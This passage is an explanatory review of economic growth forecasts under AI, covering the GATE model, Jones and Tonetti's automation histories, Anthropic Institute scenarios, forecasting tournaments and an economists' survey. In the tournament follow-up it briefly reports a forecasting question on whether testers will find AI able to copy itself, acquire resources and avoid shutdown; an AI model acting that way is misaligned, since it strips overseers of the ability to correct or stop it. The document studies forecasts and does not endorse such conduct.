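Nobody has measured the elasticity between the tasks that AI is about to take over and the rest. Jones and Tonetti infer theirs from studies of how easily machines of all kinds replace workers. Most of these studies find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which should be an upper bound for the elasticity between tasks. They also point to the share of business income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously. When a task becomes extremely cheap and people don't buy much more of it, its share of spending shrinks. The decline therefore supports an elasticity below one, but it doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.6. Korinek and colleagues took 0.5 from earlier work and note that other estimates fall on both sides of one. If the elasticity is one or higher, no task is essential and the limit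 on growth disappears.

### GATE

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links three parts in a loop. Investment in chips, data centres and research adds to "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. The compute used to train AI determines which tasks it can do, and the compute used to run it determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output is invested in more compute.

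In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of the population's consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop. Research on chips and software speeds up as the economy grows and can pay for more of it. The model leaves out all other technical progress, and taken alone, this omission makes its growth estimates too low. Its builders based the default settings on evidence and expert opinion.

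Accounts of the results conflict. Cunningham's table gives 30% growth by 2035, but the default run speeds up much sooner than this figure suggests. In the Epoch AI article *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report 23% growth in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50% to 70% of them.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe the forecast for 2027. They call the default run "far too aggressive to be plausible", and Erdil, the model's lead author, also expected 30% growth to come later. The date is probably so early because of how much the planner spends. In 2025 alone, it invests $25 trillion in AI, which is 24% of world output and 50 times the total commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. It spends so much because automating all work would be worth a large part of the roughly $50 trillion that the world's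 workers earn each year.

Epoch AI added three optional obstacles to slow growth in the model. First, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Second, investors are unsure whether AI will ever be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Third, workers who lose their jobs to AI don't move to other tasks, which makes the bottlenecks tighter. With all three obstacles, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation. The first two together reduce the model's 2025 investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual spending.

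Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI, but they concede that investors may see problems that the model leaves out. The model includes no delay while firms learn to use new technology, and it doesn't separately account for the robots that physical work requires. They were reluctant to keep adding obstacles, because at some point they would be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. That worry is fair, but it also applies to the choice of default settings. The model's more useful result is that growth could become very fast long before AI can do everything. Its predicted dates are much weaker evidence, because they depend on an investment boom on a scale that hasn't happened.

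### Jones and Tonetti's two histories

Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

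In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task brings no gain at first, because a firm switches when a machine and a worker cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people improve very little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, US total factor productivity would have grown 87% less since then, because better machines would have been confined to the same tasks.

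To project this forward, they added a feedback loop between automation and research. New ideas make machines more productive, so machines take over more tasks and output rises. A fixed share of output pays for research, so higher output funds more of it. In the model, research needs the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, so AI automates both at the same pace. The model doesn't treat research on AI separately.

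They ran the model with two histories. In the slow case, machines keep improving at the pace seen in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that an earlier draft put output 4% higher by 2040. A chart in the March 2026 draft appears to show a 3% gain by then.

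In the fast case, machines in every industry improve as quickly as those in computer manufacturing did between 1987 and 2017. Growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches almost 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. As with Roodman's curve, nobody takes that infinity literally. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, reports a later version in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger still expects at least 30% by then, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

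In the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes more generally that growth speeds up substantially only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers already do certain calculations at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing.

The long-run outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly the loop between output and ideas feeds on itself. If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at

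*g* = Φ*n*/(1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. If Φ is one or more and the population is growing, growth explodes. In the slow case Φ is 0.95 and *n* is 1%, so growth eventually settles at 0.95/0.05, or 19% a year. The economy approaches this rate so slowly that it makes little difference this century.

A value so close to one is fragile. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that uses only figures from the start of the projection:

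Φ ≈ (*p* + *r*/(1 − *σ*))/*g*₀

Here *p* is the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks (0.5%), *r* is the share of human tasks that machines take over each year (1.7%), and *g*₀ is output growth (3%). When *σ* is 0.3, Φ is about 0.98.

| Change to the slow case | Φ | Growth in the very long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 (exact) | 19% a year |
| Elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 1.3 | Explosive |
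| Half as much automation each year | 0.57 | 1.3% a year |

The slow case therefore eventually becomes explosive if it uses the elasticity from the Anthropic Institute's model. If ChatGPT overestimated past automation by a factor of two, there is no lasting acceleration in growth. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's own check, halving the amount of automation shrinks the estimated gap between the improvement of machines and of people from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their near-term forecast is more robust than their long-run one, since no version of the slow case produces rapid growth within a few decades.

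### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues take AI's future capabilities as an input rather than forecasting them, and work out what follows for growth, wages and unemployment. They attach no probabilities to the results. In their model, AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, which employs 62% of American workers. They stop at 2030 largely because better robots could change physical work after that.

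The growth estimate depends mostly on three inputs: the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the productivity gain when they do.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
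| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%. The first three inputs resemble those in Acemoglu's static formula, but the model also lets firms respond by investing more. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI, while TFP is only 13% higher. Most of the rest of the GDP gain comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger, since AI needs chips and data centres. If capital is harder to obtain, GDP is only 21% higher, and if investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, it is 43% higher.

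Additional investment also explains an apparent conflict with Jones and Tonetti. They calculate that unlimited productivity in a third of the economy would raise GDP by less than 20%. That calculation holds everything else fixed, whereas in the extreme scenario the economy can build more machines and workers move into jobs that AI can't do.

AI speeds up research very little in any of the scenarios. The research budget is a share of GDP, so a larger economy spends more on research, but new ideas accumulate slowly. In the extreme scenario, the added research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but only 0.6% of that arrives by 2030. The model includes gains from self-improving AI only through its assumed productivity figures, so Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a probable lower bound. Korinek has also worked on a model in which automated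 research makes growth explode, so the small effect here comes from this model's design and short horizon.

The scenarios begin with measurements from around mid-2026. Records of how people use Claude suggest that AI affected 14% of tasks. Based on surveys of firms, Korinek and colleagues assumed that people used it in 10% of the relevant cases. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of all work. Over three and a half years, that share grows 21-fold in the extreme scenario and almost ninefold in the substantial one. The 2030 values are assumptions, although those for affected tasks stay within published ratings of what AI could feasibly do.

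Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. This rate was calculated from respondents' answers about AI's abilities and use, and they didn't forecast it themselves. About 30% of them expected AI to save no time at all on tasks suited to it.

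### The pace of automation as a reference class

Charles Jones helped build one model in which growth takes half a century to reach 2.5%, and another in which it can reach 15% by 2030. The models differ mainly in how fast AI takes over tasks, so he didn't have to change his view of how an economy works to go from one to the other.

| Model | What AI and other machines take over | Automation of research | Source of the pace |
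|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Potentially all tasks, 30% by about 2027 in the default run | Only for chips and software, through higher spending | Evidence on computing, and expert opinion |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Nearly all tasks, over more than a century | At the same pace as other work | American business since 1950 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Nearly all tasks by about 2060 | At the same pace as other work | Computer makers, 1987–2017 |
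| Korinek and colleagues | Part of cognitive work by 2030 | Small effect | AI use in 2026, then assumptions |

We can roughly compare the two models by the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. That share was 1.7% in American business since 1950 and 4.2% in computer manufacturing. Between mid-2026 and 2030, AI alone takes over almost 9% a year in the extreme scenario and about 2.4% in the substantial scenario. Adding 1.7% for ordinary automation brings the substantial scenario to 4.1%, close to the pace in computer manufacturing. The two models then give similar growth for 2030, at 5.4% in the substantial scenario and just over 6% in Jones and Tonetti's fast case.

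*GATE* and the extreme scenario are also closer than their dates suggest. In *GATE*, growth can exceed 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. In the extreme scenario, growth is 15% when people use AI for 30% of their work. The match isn't exact, because *GATE* counts what AI can do and Korinek and colleagues count what people use it for. But all this suggests that much of the models' disagreement is about dates, which growth models can't supply.

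Choosing between Jones and Tonetti's two histories means choosing a reference class for AI. In the slow case, AI is the next in a long line of machines, after combine harvesters and industrial robots, while in the fast case it lets every industry improve the way computers did. Jones and Tonetti describe the two cases as extremes and expect a mix, but they don't say in what proportions.

Coey objects to basing the pace on past decades at all, because recent AI progress may have changed relationships that Jones and Tonetti treat as fixed, such as how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, an estimate of that difficulty from past data will be too pessimistic. Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation, but notes that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its basic parts.

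The fast case partly answers this objection because it allows for a break with the broader past. But it replaces one historical record with another, and computer makers in 1987 had nothing like today's AI either.

Coey also suggests two changes to the model. The first is to let companies direct research at the tasks holding them back, which they would have strong reasons to do. In the current model, each new idea improves machines at every task. The second is to count AI systems as a separate kind of worker that firms can add through investment, as Erdil and Besiroglu did. Both changes would probably speed up growth because they directly address the scarcity of human labour, but Coey didn't build the alternative model, so the size of the effect is unclear.

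### Whether people will want what AI produces

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, raises a different issue in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Nearly all economic studies of AI, including the Anthropic scenarios, estimate how much more the economy could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for. Coyle thinks growth comes from solving problems that people still have, so a technology stops driving growth once it has solved the problem it addresses. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity is now indispensable, yet generating it makes up only about 2% of the British economy.

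The three models already include part of this argument. When the elasticity is below one, whatever AI makes cheap takes up a shrinking share of spending, as happened with light and computers. This is why unlimited productivity in half of the tasks only doubles output.

The models are weaker on how people's wants will change. Coyle expects value to shift towards human relationships, trust and handmade things. If so, people would spend more of their income on work that AI can't do, and the bottleneck would tighten as they grew richer. *GATE* leaves out such changes and lists its simple treatment of demand among its limitations. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks, as a tractor is a new way to till soil. This leaves out entirely new products, which could make people's lives much better and give them new reasons to spend. Coyle's objection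 therefore shows that the models omit something important, but not whether including it would raise or lower the growth they predict.

A shortage of demand could also slow growth in the short run. In the extreme scenario, almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out what would happen if these people spent less and so other firms lost customers. Their 15% growth rate is for an economy that sells everything it can produce.

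### What later data could settle

Two common arguments fail in these models. The first is that growth must be explosive because AI is extremely good at some tasks. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and even unlimited productivity in it would raise GDP by about 2% or less at an elasticity of one half or lower. The second is that growth must stay near 2% as long as people are needed for something. In *GATE* and in the extreme scenario, growth reaches double digits while people still do most of the work. Whether such growth can continue depends on the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, about 0.5% a year.

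Nobody can tell in advance whether such tasks exist, and data from the early stages of automation may not settle the question. In the slow case, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always keep 3% of tasks. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

The elasticity is a little easier to study. As AI makes particular services cheap, economists can check whether their share of total spending rises or falls. But a value estimated for software or translation may not hold for nursing or construction, where replacing people may be harder.

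The pace of automation is the easiest input to observe, and Korinek and colleagues think it may become clear within a year or two which of their scenarios is closest. If the share of work done with AI grew at a steady rate from 1.4% in mid-2026, it would have to double about every 10 months to match the extreme scenario, every 14 months for the substantial one, and every 28 months for the modest one. The scenarios give almost the same GDP until the end of 2027, so the difference would show up in data on AI use before it showed up in data on growth.

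## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its follow-up

Clancy and Besiroglu debated in one article, and neither changed his estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a much larger group four months and a financial incentive to understand each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Most of the 172 questions were about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but one was about economic growth.

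### Paying people to understand their opponents

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some of the institute's posts swap the two numbers. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or two. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, while others came from fields such as nuclear weapons and biology.

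Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, which is impractical for a question about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that slow feedback makes ordinary tournaments poorly suited to such questions. The institute therefore gave prizes for good explanations. On long-run questions, it also rewarded participants for predicting the other group's answers, since a good prediction should require knowing which arguments that group finds convincing. This gave participants a reason to understand the other group without requiring them to agree with it, because they could predict its answer and still think it was wrong.

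### The question about 15% growth

For the growth question, forecasters predicted whether world output in any year before 2100 would exceed 115% of its highest previous level. A rebound from a slump wouldn't count, because the baseline is the previous peak. This threshold is much lower than Clancy and Besiroglu's, since a single year of 15% growth is enough.

The median superforecaster initially gave this a 5% chance and the median AI expert gave it 25%, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). By the end, the AI experts were still at 25%, while the superforecasters had dropped to 2.5%, according to the essay. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the exact figure, 2.75%, along with the results of a survey that the institute sent to participants afterwards, without rewards for accuracy.

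| Group | 15% growth by 2100, tournament | 15% growth by 2100, later survey | "Transformative AI" by 2070, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 3% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 19% | 10% | 16% |
| AI experts | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The 25% comes from only five AI experts, because Hadshar's breakdown for this question covers only participants who also answered the later survey. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in that survey, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. Five people can't represent a field. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) later asked economists and employees of AI companies about growth directly.

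The survey answers are also inconsistent. The institute defined transformative AI as a year of 15% growth, so the last two columns are about the same event, which can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. Yet all three groups gave the later date a lower probability. The AI experts' median was three times as high when the question called the event "transformative AI" and set the deadline 30 years earlier. Many participants evidently had no settled view of the probability, so neither the 25% nor the 5% is a precise measure of what AI experts believed.

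Even so, the survey gives a rough idea of where the groups disagreed. Superforecasters gave a median 13% chance, and AI experts 20%, that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or AI would transform the economy to a similar degree. If 15% growth requires such AI, we can estimate the chance of that growth once the AI exists by dividing each group's median for the growth by its median for the AI, both by 2070. The result is about 29% for superforecasters and 75% for AI experts. Roughly two thirds of the gap between their growth forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about what AI would do to the economy, and one third from disagreement about whether it will arrive. Dividing medians is crude, but the results are not far from Clancy's 10% to 20% and Besiroglu's 65% in the 2023 debate.

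### The follow-up on AI risk

Some readers of the results suspected that participants had spent too little time on AI, or that the experts hadn't included people who could argue the case for AI risk well. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The study examined the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. It can show how people respond to arguments about AI, but not directly why growth forecasts differ, because it did not cover growth.

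The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. It asked them to spend 24 to 80 hours over eight weeks, and some chose to do more. The median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. They debated on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind.

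Over the two months, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small convergence came partly from outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

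Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how high they would consider the risk if that happened. A question is a good crux only if a "yes" is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. After two months, they had found no crux that would settle much of the dispute.

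The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The study gives the forecasts of a typical pair, a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
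| Risk forecast before knowing | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk forecast if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk forecast if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely would. A "no" would narrow it by reassuring Yael. The expected gap, which weights the two outcomes by their probability, is about one percentage point, or 5%, smaller than the current gap.

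Participants considered whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, but the answer would not change the risk forecast of the median person in either group. They also estimated the chance that world growth would reach 15% in some year by 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and the highest sceptic forecast, 11.2%, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15%. This gap is larger than the one in the tournament, partly because the institute had chosen people who already disagreed strongly about AI.

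The two groups disagreed much less about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. Much like Clancy, the sceptics expected the remaining tasks, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption to limit AI's effects. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

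Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the dispute to broader views that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans, a more intelligent species, spread to new continents. So the groups had different reference classes in mind, and neither adopted the other's after hearing about it.

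### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

According to the essay in Asterisk Magazine, all this is because the arguments on both sides are weak, and people are right not to change their minds much in response to them. Their beliefs come mostly from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI. The magazine published the essay under its own name in August 2026, but Clancy almost certainly wrote it, since the writer is one of the sceptics and recalls taking part in the 2023 debate.

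Clancy admits that this is partly circular, since an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition. To show why the arguments themselves might be weak, he points to Jones and Tonetti's growth model, which gives explosive or nearly normal growth depending on the assumptions. A reader who doesn't know which assumptions are right learns little from it about what growth to expect.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the explanation more precise. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

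odds after the evidence = *k* × odds before

Here *k* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if very fast growth were coming than if it weren't. Suppose *k* is 2. An AI expert who starts with a 25% probability of such growth has odds of 1 to 3, which become 2 to 3, or 40%. A sceptic who starts at 2.5% has odds of 1 to 39, which become 2 to 39, or 4.9%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the expert now thinks very fast growth is almost as likely as not, while the sceptic still thinks it very unlikely.

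| Strength of the evidence (*k*) | Sceptic | AI expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (evidence against fast growth) | 1.3% | 14% | 13 points |
| 1 (no evidence) | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 40% | 35 points |
| 13 | 25% | 81% | 56 points |
| 100 | 72% | 97% | 25 points |

To raise the sceptic's forecast to the expert's original 25%, the evidence has to be 13 times as likely if fast growth is coming as if it isn't (12 times with the exact figure of 2.75%). Four independent pieces of evidence with a *k* of 2 would be enough, since together they multiply the odds by 16. But the main arguments for fast growth aren't independent, because most of them assume that AI can replace human workers almost completely.

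The table also shows that moderately strong evidence for fast growth widens the gap in percentage points, even when both sides agree on how strong the evidence is. Only very strong evidence brings their forecasts back together. A forecaster who sees the gap growing might wrongly conclude that the other side is ignoring the evidence.

The follow-up's two months of discussion had little effect on the odds each group gave to catastrophe. At the start, the groups' odds differed by a factor of more than 300. The sceptics' odds then rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.3.

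The tournament results fit less well with the explanation that the two groups differ only in their starting beliefs. The superforecasters lowered their probability on the growth question from 5% to 2.75%, which almost halved the odds. If the AI experts had seen the same evidence and judged it equally strong, their probability would have fallen from 25% to about 15%, but it didn't change. There were few experts, so this could be chance. Otherwise, the two groups must have heard different arguments or judged the same ones differently.

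Another comparison suggests that the two groups did judge arguments differently. Hadshar put their forecasts of AI spending and improvements in algorithms into Epoch AI's model for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. The model gave a 53% chance by 2070 with the superforecasters' numbers and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly, the superforecasters had given 3.8% and the experts 16%. The results aren't fully comparable, because the model predicts what AI will be able to do and the direct question was about growth. But the difference is large enough to suggest that neither group trusted the chain of reasoning from more computing power to a transformed economy, and that the superforecasters trusted it even less than the experts. In the follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found that the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

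### Other explanations for the deadlock

The easiest alternative explanation to test is that participants disagreed because they had too little time, and the follow-up makes this unlikely. At the end, each participant listed the three best arguments for each side, and supporters and opponents of a position mostly listed the same arguments for it. Some participants may still have missed something deeper, and the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics. But if participants disagreed mainly because they didn't understand the arguments, 80 hours should have changed the sceptics' forecasts by more than 0.02 percentage points.

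Group loyalty is harder to rule out. Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more.

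This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information. That is reasonable, but it creates a problem for Clancy's explanation. If starting beliefs summarise a lifetime of evidence, then an opponent's starting belief does too, and it deserves some weight. People who learn only from those who already agree with them ignore that evidence.

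Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together on when advanced AI would arrive. The spread of their estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. The superforecasters were therefore willing to change their minds, at least toward the views of other superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, blame low stakes. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would make the same forecasts. These participants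 also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be, which is stronger evidence because the tournament rewarded them for predicting those forecasts accurately.

The superforecasters' view of growth is harder to attribute to low stakes, because their median forecast was similar with rewards (2.75% in the tournament) and without them (3% in the survey).

The experts also had good reason not to defer to the superforecasters. In one large project that established the superforecasters' reputation, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast for 2100 looks more than 100 times as far ahead, and nobody knows how much of their skill remains at that range. AI experts have no track record at that range either. The evidence on whom to trust is therefore also weak, and it gives neither group much reason to defer to the other.

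### How the first questions turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The participants made their last forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
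|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups' views of AI progress equally should now trust the experts' view more. If the four results count as a single surprise with a *k* of about 2.5, the probability that the experts have the better view rises from 50% to 71%. If they count as four independent surprises, it rises to 98%. The lower figure is closer to the truth, because the same advances in language models led to all four results.

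Experts also expected fast progress in green technology, but it was slower than they forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and green technology, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, so the AI experts' success may partly reflect a general optimism about their own technology.

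Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that recent trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and forecasts of long-run risk, so the results don't show which side is right about the distant future. It didn't report whether accuracy correlated with forecasts of growth.

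AI's progress in mathematics did change at least one well-known forecaster's mind. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a post called "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In the post, he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, citing its rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason. The arguments for fast progress had been familiar for years, but the mathematical results were new and came sooner than many people had expected, which made them strong evidence under Bayes' rule.

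The sceptics in the follow-up had also said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. If testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But Patel's new forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and the sceptics already thought that powerful AI was very likely by 2100. Mathematical results can be a reason to expect such AI sooner, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly hospitals, builders and governments would adopt it, which is what most of the disagreement about growth is about.

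More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AI with human-level general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. Others cover the size of the labour force in OECD countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services.

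## The 2025–2026 survey of economists and AI experts

The tournament results gave rough evidence that forecasters disagree more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. Tom Cunningham, who collected the published forecasts, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics".

If Cunningham is right, experts could settle much of the dispute within a few years by seeing what new AI models can do. If the dispute is instead about economics, both sides could agree that AI had become extraordinarily capable and still expect very different growth.

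Cunningham named three economic questions that seemed to matter less than the pace of AI progress: how much AI affects the economy now, how fast firms adopt it, and how easily its output can replace what people produce. The published forecasts partly support this. Korinek and Suh assume machines that can do all human work in their scenario of 18% growth, and Acemoglu agrees that very large gains would require something close to that. But Clancy and Besiroglu assumed the same AI and still disagreed.

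Forecasters make their own assumptions about AI, so their published forecasts can't settle the question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) therefore gave all respondents the same descriptions of future AI and asked what growth would follow.

### Three versions of 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in the AI industry and 25 researched AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations. Respondents took eight hours on average.

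Respondents first read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. For each one, they estimated the chance that a panel of experts would choose it at that time as the best match for what AI could actually do.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer is better |
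| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs quickly improve solar cells | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it could perform as reliably as a professional at the same cost or less. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation or slow adoption might delay its use.

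The groups gave rapid progress similar probabilities, with AI experts at 16%, superforecasters at 13% and the public at 18%. Respondents then forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first with no assumption about AI and then under each scenario.

| Median forecast of yearly growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
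| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For the current decade, all four groups expect growth to stay almost the same as in the last few years, although the economists' 2.5% is above most official forecasts. Rapid progress would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. Growth of 3.5% would still be slower than the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast is close to 30%.

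This is partly because the economists expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one will fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Labour productivity would grow by 4% a year, faster than GDP. They also expect slow adoption. Even with AI that outperforms every freelance programmer, they think people will use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030, rising to 62% in 2050.

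### The past cases in the economists' reasons

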